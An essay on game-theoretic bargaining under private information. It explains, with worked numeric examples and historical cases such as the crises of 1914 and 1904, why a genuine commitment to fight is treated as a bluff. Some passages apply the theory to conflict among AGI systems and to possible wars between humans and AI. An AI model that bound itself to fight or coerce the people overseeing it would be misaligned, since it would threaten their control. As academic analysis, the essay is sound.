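# Private information about resolve: how genuine commitments are mistaken for bluffs

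## The puzzle of costly conflict and what a committed agent is

Resolve is how much loss an agent will bear before it accepts less than it demands. The agent may be a government in a border dispute, a union threatening a strike, a litigant, or an AI system negotiating on someone's behalf. An agent usually knows its own resolve better than its rival does. Its resolve is then private information, which is a fact relevant to the dispute that one side knows about itself and the other cannot observe.

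Private information about resolve can ruin a negotiation. Suppose an agent has irrevocably committed to fight unless it gets its terms, but cannot prove it. Its rival has reason to suspect a bluff, because an uncommitted agent would make the same claim. If the rival refuses, the two end up in a fight that both would have preferred to avoid. Breakdown is the general term for a costly fight, or a failure to agree, when some settlement would have been better for both sides. War is the most destructive kind of breakdown, and the theory of war supplies many of the concepts needed to analyze this problem.

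### Why there should be a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon began from the fact that wars are costly and yet recur. He argued that even a leader who expects to gain from a war would gain more by getting the same result without fighting, and so would the leader on the other side. Many historians had explained wars by saying that leaders weighed the likely gains against the costs and judged the gamble worthwhile. Fearon thought this missed the point, because it does not explain what kept the two sides from a settlement that both preferred to war.

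A little algebra shows that such a settlement exists. Two states, A and B, dispute something that they can divide in any proportion, such as territory. A's share is x, a number between 0 and 1, and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

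A prefers a settlement to fighting whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, whenever x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. The range is cA + cB wide, so it exists as long as fighting has any cost.

In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each of them (half of 100, minus 20), and neither should accept less. Both players do better than fighting with any split that gives each more than 30 dollars, from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31 in whole dollars.

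The players need not be equally strong. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, fighting is worth 60 dollars to A and nothing to B, and the range runs from 60 to 100 dollars for A. Greater strength shifts the range in A's favor, but its width stays at 40 dollars, the total cost of fighting.

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought especially restrictive. First, both sides know that there is some true probability that A will win, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, each side likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If either side prefers the sure half, the range is wider. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

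### Why fights happen anyway

Fearon found two explanations that hold up for rational states acting as single agents, and a third that is logically sound but less convincing.

The explanation of costly conflict that matters most for hidden commitments is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose both players in the 100-dollar example are certain they would win. Each now values fighting at 80 dollars, so no split can satisfy both. Such mutual overconfidence is a common explanation of how wars start, but Fearon pointed out that it leaves the main question unanswered. Rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other does not, and the question is why they don't share that information, since doing so would reveal a deal that suits both.

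Private information about resolve can also lead to fighting. A and B can agree exactly on who would win and still fight, because A does not know how much B minds the losses from fighting and so misjudges what B will put up with. B telling A may not solve this, because B also wants a good deal and might get one by exaggerating its willingness to fight.

Sometimes a state has an incentive to conceal what it knows. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and a plan to exploit them, but it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe bare assertions about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan might have spoiled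 it. Russia held out in the negotiations, and Japan went to war.

Fearon's other main explanation is that the two sides cannot commit to peace, which can happen even if they know everything about each other. Fearon pictured two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise of peace that the other should trust. Suppose that, in the 100-dollar example, a surprise attack gives the attacker a 75 percent chance of winning. Attacking by surprise is then worth 55 dollars to either side. A peaceful split is safe only if each side gets at least 55 dollars, which would take 110 dollars. Both would still prefer an even split to an open fight, which is worth 30 dollars to each, but neither can rely on the other to honour the split.

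Preventive war has the same structure, spread over time. A rising state cannot commit now to not demanding more once it is stronger. If its rival expects to lose enough power, relative to the rival's own costs of fighting, the rival does better to attack now. On Fearon's analysis, the rival fears the peace it would later have to accept more than it fears a later attack.

The weaker explanation is that the prize cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and only one could hold it. Fearon doubted that many disputes are truly like this. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or hold a lottery for a prize they can't divide. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

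### A commitment that binds but does not show

The word "commitment" can cause confusion here. Fearon's gunslingers want to promise peace but cannot make the promise binding. The agent in the opening case is already bound by its commitment to fight, but it has no way to show this to its rival. Its problem is one of private information, because the rival cannot observe the commitment itself.

Someone might want to be bound to fight because giving up the freedom to concede can win a bargain. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gave this classic answer, using the sale of a house. The house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person to forfeit 5,000 dollars if the buyer pays more than 16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than 21,000 dollars in all, so the seller can either take 16,000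 or lose the sale.

Two conditions have to hold for this to work, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that the commitment must be irrevocable. Schelling noticed that the seller might go to the third person, threaten to sell at 16,000 dollars (in which case the bet pays nothing), and offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, which would end the commitment if the third person accepted. A firmer device is a buying agent whose board of directors has authorised at most 16,000 dollars and cannot meet again for several months. A commitment is irrevocable in this sense if neither the agent nor anyone who controls it can undo the commitment before the house is sold, even if they could do so later.

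The seller must also see and understand the commitment. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility". A commitment can be irrevocable without the other side seeing it, since a sealed instruction that nobody can alter is as binding as a published one.

A committed agent is bound to carry out its threat or hold its demand, however much it loses by doing so. A flexible agent will back down when that is to its advantage, but it may claim to be committed in the same words and with the same show of determination, so a rival has difficulty telling which kind it faces.

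That difficulty matters only for some demands. In the 100-dollar case, if A is bound to insist on 65 dollars, B would keep 35 by giving in and can expect 30 from fighting, so B gives in if it believes A. If A is bound to insist on 75, B would keep only 25. That demand is outside the bargaining range, so B will fight even if it believes A.

Commitments to keep a promise can also be hidden. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, analysed borrowers who offer an investor an interest rate and may later default, in which case a court gives their assets to the investor. A borrower with large assets loses the most by defaulting, so its promise to repay is the strongest. But that strength does not help the borrower if the investor cannot see the assets. Under a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer, every borrower gets the payoff that the weakest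 borrower would get if the investor knew that borrower's assets. Li's strong borrower loses only the better terms it would have got by proving its assets. An agent with a hidden commitment to fight stands to lose more, because a rival that disbelieves it may refuse its demand and set off the fight.

### Resolve from preferences and resolve from a bound policy

Political scientists mostly use "resolve" for something that comes from what an agent wants and what it is like. Jonathan Mercer, quoted in a War on the Rocks essay, defines it as the extent to which a state will risk war for its objectives. Joshua Kertzer argued in a talk at UC Santa Barbara that resolve combines the stakes of the situation with traits such as patience, attitude to risk, concern for honour and self-control. Fearon's model represents this kind of resolve as a low cost of fighting, because cA is A's cost of fighting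 relative to how much A cares about the prize.

A committed agent can behave in the same way for a different reason. Compare two versions of A in the 100-dollar case. The first has a fighting cost of 5 dollars instead of 20, so a fight is worth 45 dollars to it. The second has the ordinary cost of 20 dollars, so a fight is worth only 30, but a fixed policy binds it to refuse anything below 45. B offers each of them 40 dollars, and both fight. Compared with accepting the offer, the first gains 5 dollars by fighting, while the second loses 10 by keeping to its policy.

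Schelling drew the same distinction between threats. With some, the threatener only informs the other side of incentives it already has, as when a country says it will fight if attacked. Others concern an act that the threatener would not want to carry out when the time came. These threats need a commitment behind them and are harder to believe. If B studies A's finances, stakes and tolerance for losses, it may well discover that A minds fighting very little. But evidence about preferences can mislead when a policy will decide what an agent does. If B studied the agent with the fixed policy in the same way, it would find that the agent ought to settle for 40 dollars, which would make the agent's claim look more like a bluff.

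### The causes of conflict among AI systems

In their series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) adapted Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. The part titled *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* contains the taxonomy, which covers agents that maximise expected utility. In this taxonomy, a conflict is costly when all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome to the one they get.

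Two of its main causes come from Fearon: private information that agents have no incentive or no ability to disclose, and inability to commit to a peaceful settlement. To avoid the confusion described above, Clifton and colleagues renamed Fearon's commitment problems "commitment inability problems". They also treated indivisible prizes as mostly a matter of commitment. A lottery over a holy site, for example, works only if both sides first bind themselves to accept the result, because otherwise the loser can fight on. Their full list has a separate entry for cases in which the agents cannot randomise at all.

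The new main cause is miscoordination. Fearon assumed that the sides will find a good equilibrium (a pair of strategies, each the best reply to the other) if one is available. Clifton and colleagues dropped this assumption, because a rational agent can still guess wrongly what the other will do. Two drivers heading for each other may both keep going because each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Incompatible commitments are a form of miscoordination in which each agent binds itself to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to, and the demands add up to more than there is to share.

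The authors believe that the three main causes cover all but a few implausible cases. Their full list includes those cases too, and they argue informally that it is exhaustive. The central step of their argument is a known result about agents with complete information. If such agents can make their commitments conditional on each other's and can randomise jointly, then any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be reached in some equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is bad, the agents must lack complete information, the ability to make such commitments or the ability to randomise jointly. The remaining entries on the list cover agents that had a better equilibrium available but did not coordinate on it.

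An agent's preferences can also make it act as if it were committed. Clifton and colleagues describe an "unforgiving" agent, which would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred terms. Two such agents with different preferred terms clash just as two committed agents would, although neither chose to be bound. Unlike an unforgiving agent, though, a committed agent may be carrying out a policy that leaves it worse off than the compromise it refused.

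Others have applied the theory to AI with a different emphasis. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names strategic uncertainty and the inability to commit to peace as two major causes of costly conflict, but it defines "conflict" broadly enough to include the overuse of a shared resource. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that wars between humans and AI systems are unusually likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Goldstein's account of information failures centres on disagreement about who would win. Fearon's model also allows for a failure in which people measure an AI system's power correctly but misjudge whether it would back down.

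In the taxonomy, an unprovable commitment to fight is an informational problem, because the rival doesn't know whether the agent can still back down. Clifton and colleagues list the credibility of an agent's commitments, along with its resolve and its strength in combat, among the things an agent may know about itself and might want to reveal. Only one agent needs to be committed for this problem to arise, and its demand may leave the rival better off than a fight would.

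## How a real commitment gets treated as a bluff

Fearon's model of bargaining under private information has two moves. State A chooses a division of the prize and presents it to B as a fait accompli, then B either accepts it or goes to war. As before, A's share is x and B's is 1 − x, A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs A cA and B cB.

### Demanding more at the risk of war

If A knows what a war would cost B, there is no war. B will accept any division inside the bargaining range, so A takes p + cB, the largest share in that range. In the 100-dollar example, A keeps 70 and B accepts 30 because it could not expect more from a fight.

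Things change when only B knows its own cost. B still fights if fighting is worth more to it than 1 − x, which happens when cB is less than x − p. But A can now only estimate how likely that is. If H(x − p) is the probability that B's cost is below x − p, then demanding x is worth this much to A on average:

H(x − p) × (p − cA) + (1 − H(x − p)) × x

The first part is the chance of war times what war is worth to A. The second is the chance of peace times A's share. A bigger demand gives A more if B accepts it, but makes B less likely to accept.

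Suppose that, in the 100-dollar example, B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 dollars. A can play safe by keeping 50, since even if fighting cost B nothing, B would expect to get no more than the other 50. If A keeps 60 instead, B fights when its cost is below 10 dollars, which happens a quarter of the time. A then gets 30 from the fights and 60 from the settlements, for an average of 52.50, more than the safe 50. If A keeps 70, B fights half the time and A's average falls back to 50. A's best demand is 60, which carries a 25 percent risk of war.

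Fearon proved that, under very broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's cost of fighting is not too large. In this example, A would avoid all risk of war only if a fight cost it 40 dollars or more. Historians have attributed several wars to wrong guesses of this kind. For example, they argue that North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend South Korea, and that the United States then misjudged whether China would defend North Korea.

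### When B may be committed

The same reasoning applies if B's private information is about a commitment. The prize is again 100 dollars, and a fight is again worth 30 dollars to each side. A now knows what fighting would cost B, but not whether B is committed. A committed B fights unless it gets 60 dollars. A flexible B may claim it will do the same, but it accepts 30 dollars if that is all A offers. Let z be the probability that B is committed, given what A knows.

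Only two offers are worth considering, 60 and 30, because an offer in between would give a flexible B more than it needs without satisfying a committed one. If A concedes and offers 60, both kinds of B accept, and A keeps 40. If A offers 30, a flexible B accepts and A keeps 70, but a committed B fights and A gets 30.

When A offers 30, it is calling, which means refusing the demand to find out whether it is a bluff. Compared with conceding, calling gains A 30 dollars if B is flexible and loses it 10 if B is committed. On average, calling brings A 70 × (1 − z) + 30 × z, or 70 − 40z. That is more than the 40 it gets by conceding whenever z is below 0.75, so A should call unless B is at least three times as likely to be committed as flexible.

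At z = 0.5, calling is worth 50 dollars to A and conceding is worth 40, so A calls. Half the time B is committed, and they fight. Each expects 30 dollars from the fight, but if A had conceded, A would have had 40 and B 60.

| Probability that B is committed (z) | A's average from calling | A's payoff from conceding | A's better choice | Risk of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 66.00 | 40 | Call | 10% |
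| 0.25 | 60.00 | 40 | Call | 25% |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 40 | Call | 50% |
| 0.70 | 42.00 | 40 | Call | 70% |
| 0.74 | 40.40 | 40 | Call | 74% |
| 0.80 | 38.00 | 40 | Concede | 0% |

A always calls when z, the probability that B is committed, is below 0.75, so the risk of a fight equals z. At 0.75 A is indifferent, and above that the risk drops to zero. The average loss from fighting is greatest just below the threshold. At z = 0.74, A gains an average of only 40 cents by calling, but each fight destroys 40 dollars, so the two sides together lose an average of 29.60 dollars.

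The change at the threshold is even more abrupt for a B that really is committed. It is certain to end up in a fight whether z is 0.1 or 0.74, because A calls in both cases. Evidence that raises A's estimate from 10 to 70 percent therefore doesn't help B, and only evidence that raises the estimate past the threshold prevents a fight.

The cliff is this sharp because B can be only one of two kinds. When B's cost could lie anywhere in a range, extra credibility helped gradually. If A learns that B's cost is at most 30 dollars rather than 40, A's best demand falls from 60 to 55, and the risk of war falls from 25 to about 17 percent. In practice, A might also be unsure how much a committed B insists on, which could replace the cliff with several smaller steps.

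The threshold depends on the stakes. In *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, Leventoğlu (2022) derived a formula for a state whose rival has either a high cost of war, ch, or a low one, cl. A state with cost cS should make an offer that both kinds of rival accept when the probability that the rival's cost is low is at least (ch − cl) / (ch + cS). A committed B behaves as if fighting were worth 60 dollars to it, which is equivalent to a cost of −10. Leventoğlu assumes positive costs, but the algebra still works with a negative one and gives a threshold of 30 / 40, or 0.75.

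By the same formula, a commitment to a smaller demand needs less credibility. If B were bound to insist on 40 dollars instead of 60, A would concede once z reached 0.25. A also concedes at a lower z if fighting would cost it more. If fighting cost A 40 dollars instead of 20, the threshold for a demand of 60 would be 0.5.

### Calling without misjudging

In this example, A treats a real commitment as a bluff even though its beliefs about B are accurate. At z = 0.5, A correctly thinks there is an even chance that B is committed. At z = 0.7, A thinks B is probably telling the truth but calls anyway, because it stands to gain three times as much as it stands to lose.

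Psychological explanations of war rest on errors in thinking rather than private information. Geoffrey Blainey, a historian whom Fearon discusses, attributed leaders' excessive confidence in victory to moods with no basis in fact. Analysts with identical evidence may also disagree simply because the world is too complicated for them. Fearon thought this entirely plausible, but classed it as bounded rationality (the limits of what people can work out). Clearer thinking could reduce both kinds of error, but it would not stop A from calling at z = 0.5, because A has already reasoned correctly and lacks only a fact that B knows.

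Although real leaders are presumably less careful than A, Fearon noticed a pattern in the diplomatic record that fits the model. During crises, leaders very often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight, but he knew of no clear case in which they took an opponent's firmness as a sign that they themselves were more likely to lose. So leaders seem to treat resolve as something uncertain that they can learn about, though the pattern doesn't show whether they weigh the odds well.

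### What any bargaining procedure could achieve

In the running example, A makes one offer and B cannot haggle. Real negotiations have no fixed rules, and a result that holds for one procedure may fail for another. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore asked what could happen under any procedure, including direct talks, mediation and arbitration. They assumed that the process ends in either a settlement or a war, and that each side can always fight instead of accepting a settlement it likes less than war.

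Their method relies on a theorem called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, however complicated, one can construct a simpler procedure in which each side privately reports its type to a referee, who then announces the outcome those types would have reached in the original. If no type could gain by imitating another in the original, no type can gain by lying to the referee. To show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to rule out the simpler procedures in which neither side gains by lying.

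If the costs of war are the only private information, some procedure can guarantee peace. An arbitrator can propose giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning, which is an even split in the 100-dollar example. A war would give each side the same share on average, minus the cost of fighting, so both sides accept the proposal no matter what their costs are.

A procedure that always avoids war cannot give more resolved states better settlements than less resolved ones. If B got a better settlement when its costs of war were low, a B with high costs would pretend they were low, because doing so would carry no risk of war. Fey and Ramsay proved that under such a procedure each side must expect the same settlement whatever its costs. When costs can be as low as zero, that settlement must equal the side's chance of winning.

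The running example falls outside these assumptions, because Fey and Ramsay required costs to be zero or more and a committed B acts as if its cost were negative. A committed B would turn down the arbitrator's 50 dollars and fight. But the argument about imitation still applies. A procedure that never ends in a fight has to give a flexible B as much on average as a committed B, who will not take less than 60 dollars. Such procedures exist, because A would rather pay anything up to 70 dollars than fight. One example is a rule that always awards B 60 dollars.

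A has little reason to agree to such a rule. At z = 0.5 the rule would give it 40 dollars at most, while calling brings it 50 on average. Leventoğlu raised this problem with a different example. Two states dispute a prize of 20, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War costs 2 for S, the state that sets the rules. For D it costs either 1 or 5 with equal probability, and only D knows which. An even split would give each state 10 and guarantee peace. But if S makes a final offer of 6, the high-cost D accepts it and the low-cost D fights, which leaves S with 11 on average, more than it would get from the even split. An offer of 5 would raise S's average to 11.5, which also beats the 11 that S could get without risking war by offering D 9.

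Fey and Ramsay reached a bleaker result for private information about strength, where both sides know the costs of fighting but each knows something about the likely outcome that the other does not. If the total cost is low enough, no procedure can guarantee peace. Egypt and Syria faced this kind of uncertainty before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

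For example, suppose A and B are in a dispute over 100 dollars. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own type. Equally matched sides have an even chance of winning a fight, and a strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, so a strong side expects to win 65 percent of the time. If fighting costs each side 10 dollars, a strong side expects to gain 55 dollars from it. A procedure that always keeps the peace must give a strong side at least that much, and it must give a weak side the same because a weak side can imitate a strong one. That would take 110 dollars, so the two sides must sometimes fight unless an outsider adds the missing 10 dollars. If fighting costs each side 20 dollars, a strong side expects to gain only 45 dollars from it, and an even split keeps the peace.

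A hidden commitment on one side is more like a private cost than private strength. Whether B is committed affects what B will do, but not what a fight is worth to A, which is 30 dollars either way. As long as only B can be committed and its demand lies inside the bargaining range, some settlement will always satisfy everyone, but A prefers to gamble that B is bluffing.

Fey and Ramsay also proved that, when costs are private, a state with a lower cost of war is never less likely to end up in one. This depends on there being no option between peace and war. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, added limited responses such as sanctions, cyberattacks and small airstrikes. In one of their examples, a weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited response, so it goes to war. A strong defender gets 0.2 from war but 0.3 from the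 limited response, so it chooses the limited response. Kenkel and Schram compare this to Israel's response after it discovered in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Israel had a secret means of disabling Syrian air defences that would have helped it in a war, but used it for a single strike on the reactor.

A policy that binds B to full-scale war rules out this kind of restraint. B could instead bind itself to a milder punishment. A would then risk less by calling, so it would call even at a higher probability that B was committed.

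### How much depends on the take-it-or-leave-it offer

More bargaining does not generally produce a better kind of outcome. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, studied disputes in which one side has private information about what war is worth. They looked at procedures with no built-in element of chance, and at equilibria in which neither side randomises. However many offers and counteroffers such a procedure allows, all the types below some level of strength settle on identical terms, and all the types above it fight. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer could always have produced the same result.

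Their model has a continuous range of types, but the reasoning also applies to the running example. Either both kinds of B settle for the same amount and the risk of breakdown is zero, or the flexible B settles, the committed B fights, and the risk is z. These are the same two possible risks as with a single offer. (In a very bad equilibrium, both kinds might fight.)

A does no better by calling first and conceding later, for example by offering 30 and then 60 if B refuses. Fey and Kenkel allowed the uninformed side to keep making new offers and found that the outcome was the same as with one offer. If B expects a better offer to follow a refusal, every type of B refuses the first one, so A learns nothing from the refusal and faces the same choice as before. Fey and Kenkel also proved that the uninformed side cannot do better than an ultimatum, even if it can choose any procedure.

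These results may not hold for every kind of commitment. Fey and Kenkel warned that delays could become possible if a state's private information were not how much it values war but whether it is a "crazy type", which follows a fixed pattern of behaviour. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, modelled leaders who suspect that their adversaries always behave aggressively, even when they gain nothing from it. In their model, peace is the only equilibrium outcome if it is common knowledge that both leaders are rational, but suspicion alone is enough to make other outcomes possible. The committed B in the running example fights as soon as A refuses. If B waited first, A might have time to learn that B was committed.

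In some models, haggling does end peacefully. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, thought it odd that so many models predict either immediate agreement or war, since many real agreements follow a series of offers and counteroffers. They found peaceful equilibria in a model of this kind, provided the state dissatisfied with the status quo is patient enough. This is consistent with the general theory because, as Fey and Ramsay pointed out, every type of the informed state gets the same payoff in those equilibria.

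Fey and Kenkel also looked for evidence in 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. They counted a crisis as involving an ultimatum if someone made a specific demand, backed it with a threat of force and set a deadline. Earlier scholars had expected ultimatums to make war more likely. Ultimatums were instead associated with slightly less war, after controls for factors such as the issue at stake and the involvement of major powers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of a clear effect fits the theory, in which states choose whichever procedure serves them best and ultimatums are only one of several equally good options. The support is weak, because noisy data could also hide a real effect.

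The 0.75 figure is less robust than the overall pattern because it assumes that a flexible B, once called, backs down all the way to 30 dollars. If a flexible B could hold out for an even split instead, calling would bring A 50 dollars from a flexible B and 30 from a committed one, and A would concede once z reached 0.5. The more a flexible B can still get after A calls, the less A gains by calling and the less credibility a committed B needs.

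If B makes the final offer, A's doubts about B's commitment no longer matter. Suppose B demands 60 dollars and, under the rules, a refusal leads to a fight whether or not B is committed. A can accept and keep 40 dollars, or refuse and expect 30. A accepts even if it is certain that B is not committed, because even a flexible B can't back down after a refusal.

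## Why a committed agent is not believed when it says so

Private information alone does not explain a fight. In the running example, A would concede if it knew that B was committed, and B loses nothing by telling A, so why doesn't B say so? Fearon likewise asked why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

### Why talk changes nothing

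Cheap talk is a statement that binds nobody and has no direct effect on either side's payoff. Fearon added it to the take-it-or-leave-it model. Before A makes its demand, B can announce anything it likes about its interests and what it would fight for. Fearon proved that A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and that the overall risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

The proof shows by contradiction that A's demand cannot depend on what B announces. Suppose A would demand less after B says "we will fight for this province" than after B says "we might let it go". Any B willing to accept A's demand would rather accept the smaller one, so it makes the tough announcement, however little it wants to fight. Only Bs that would reject the larger demand are left to make the mild announcement. A would then be making a demand that was certain to be rejected, which it would never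 do, because it could do better with a modest demand that every B would accept.

If a single demand is A's best choice after every announcement, it is also A's best choice on average across all of them. Before anyone could talk, A was already choosing the demand that was best on average, so A makes the same demand now.

In the running example, a flexible B gets 30 dollars if A thinks it is flexible and 60 if A believes it is committed. It loses nothing by claiming to be committed, because if A calls, B backs down and still gets 30. If A conceded to every B that made this claim, every B would make it. A would then learn nothing from the claim, and at even odds A should call.

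Some flexible Bs may admit they are flexible, but this doesn't help the committed ones. Suppose 30 Bs are committed and 30 are flexible. As long as A calls every claim of commitment, a flexible B gets 30 dollars whether it bluffs or admits it is flexible, so some may admit it. If 20 do, 30 of the 40 Bs still claiming to be committed really are. At that 75 percent, A is indifferent between calling and conceding, so it can keep calling. If one more B admitted it was flexible, A should concede to the rest, and all 21 honest Bs would wish they had bluffed. Talk can therefore raise A's belief that a B claiming commitment is committed from 50 percent to 75, but not far enough to win a concession, and the 30 committed Bs still end up in fights. Fearon noted that his own model may have equilibria like this, in which announcements change A's beliefs but not its demand.

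Fearon's proof assumes that A does not choose its demand at random. He conjectured that the result holds without this assumption but could not prove it. It does hold in the running example, because if any claim sometimes won a concession, every flexible B would make whichever claim worked most often, and A would be back at even odds with no reason to concede.

Talk is more useful when the two sides want the same thing. Two drivers who need to keep to the same side of the road can say which side, since neither gains by misleading the other. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory that cheap talk can be informative if interests are aligned closely enough, and that a reliable record or repeated dealings can also make it credible. Fearon likewise made an exception for states that meet often enough in similar disputes to build a reputation. An agent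 that has committed itself for a single dispute, against a rival it has never met, has no record to make its claim credible.

### Exaggerating resolve and hiding strength

The crisis of July 1914 shows how a true warning can be discounted when its audience expects a bluff. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote to the ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia did fight, but the warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would have had reason to say the same thing even if it meant to back down.

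The Germans also suspected that other powers took German warnings for bluffs. On 26 July the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that France and Britain might think Germany was bluffing when it said that mobilisation meant war, and might bluff in return by promising to support Russia.

Besides the problem of exaggeration, Bethmann was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria. If he revealed it, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he might lose the Social Democrats' support at home and turn British opinion against him. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29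 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down. This partly answers Fearon's question, since the Germans could not ask without giving away their own position and had little reason to trust the answer.

Japan's private information in 1904 was mainly about its military strength. Japan and Russia exchanged proposals through 1903, but Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Tsar and his advisers saw a war in Asia as a costly diversion and did not want one, but they believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Almost all historians who have examined the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. The Russians lacked a good estimate of Japan's army, which had seen little fighting but had gone through a decade of reform, training and investment. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a better estimate.

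Japan could not reveal its war plan to prove its strength without putting the plan at risk. A committed agent is usually in a simpler position, because it wants its rival to know about the commitment. But it can face the same problem if the evidence that would prove the commitment also shows the rival how to get around it.

### Hidden power to keep a promise

Imitation can also destroy the value of a hidden commitment to keep a promise, as it does in Li's main example. A borrower offers an interest rate r, and an investor decides how much to lend. Lending an amount i costs the investor i + i²/2, and the borrower turns the loan into 2i. The borrower then either repays i + ri or defaults and loses its endowment (the assets it started with) to the investor.

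An investor who is sure of being repaid earns ri − i²/2, which is greatest when i equals r. The borrower is then left with 2r − (r + r²), or r − r². Its preferred rate is 0.5, which gives it 0.25. But it will repay only if the repayment, r + r², does not exceed the endowment it would lose by defaulting. At a rate of 0.5 the repayment is 0.75, so only a borrower with an endowment of at least 0.75 can credibly offer that rate. A borrower with an endowment of 0.24 can credibly offer at most 0.2, which means repaying 0.24 and keeping 0.16.

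Now suppose the investor cannot see the endowments and takes an offer of 0.5 as a sign of a strong borrower, one with an endowment of 0.75. The weak borrower, with 0.24, will make the same offer, receive a loan of 0.5, default on it and end up with 1 − 0.24, or 0.76. This is far better than 0.16, so the two kinds of borrower cannot reveal themselves by offering different rates.

Strong and weak borrowers might still offer the same rate. If nine borrowers in ten are strong and every borrower offers 0.5, the investor allows for the defaults and lends 0.35. A strong borrower repays and gets 0.175, which is still better than 0.16, while a weak borrower defaults and gets 0.46. Nobody wants to offer a different rate if the investor would take any other offer as a sign of weakness.

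The Intuitive Criterion, which the economists Cho and Kreps introduced in 1987, restricts beliefs like that last one. Under it, an observer who sees a move that no type was expected to make must not attribute it to a type that would lose by making it however the observer responded, as long as some other type could gain by it.

Suppose a borrower unexpectedly offers a rate of 0.34 instead of the shared rate of 0.5. The investor would lend at most 0.34 at that rate, even if certain of repayment. A weak borrower would default on such a loan and get 0.44, less than the 0.46 it already gets, so it has no reason to make the offer. A strong borrower would repay and get about 0.22 instead of 0.175. The investor must therefore conclude that the borrower is strong and lend the full 0.34. Every strong borrower then prefers the new rate and abandons the shared one. But strong borrowers can't settle at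 0.34 either. Once the shared rate is gone, if the investor trusted everyone who offered 0.34, weak borrowers would offer it too, and default.

Li proved that every arrangement in which some borrowers repay and others default on the same offer breaks down in this way. The arrangement that survives has a rate of 0.2, which even the weak borrower would repay, and gives both types a payoff of 0.16. A strong borrower cannot set itself apart with a different offer, because any offer that tempts it tempts the weak borrower at least as much, so the investor can go on suspecting weakness. The result is the same whether one borrower in a thousand is weak or one in two.

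The theorem depends heavily on the Intuitive Criterion. In the example, the outcome that satisfies the criterion is worse for everyone than the shared rate of 0.5. The strong borrower gets 0.16 instead of 0.175, the weak one 0.16 instead of 0.46, and the investor 0.02 instead of about 0.085. Li describes the criterion as one of the weakest standard restrictions of its kind, but people who were benefiting from the shared rate might not reason so strictly about a surprising offer.

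Li's model concerns promises, and only part of it carries over to threats. In both cases, an agent with less commitment power can copy what a stronger one says or offers, so commitment power that nobody can see earns no special reward. But in the running example, A concedes if it thinks the chance that B is committed is above 75 percent, and flexible Bs then benefit because A cannot tell them from committed ones. In Li's model, strong borrowers stop weaker ones from benefiting in this way by offering cheaper terms that only strong borrowers would honour. A committed B cannot do this because it is bound to demand 60 dollars, and a flexible B could use any words it adds just as effectively.

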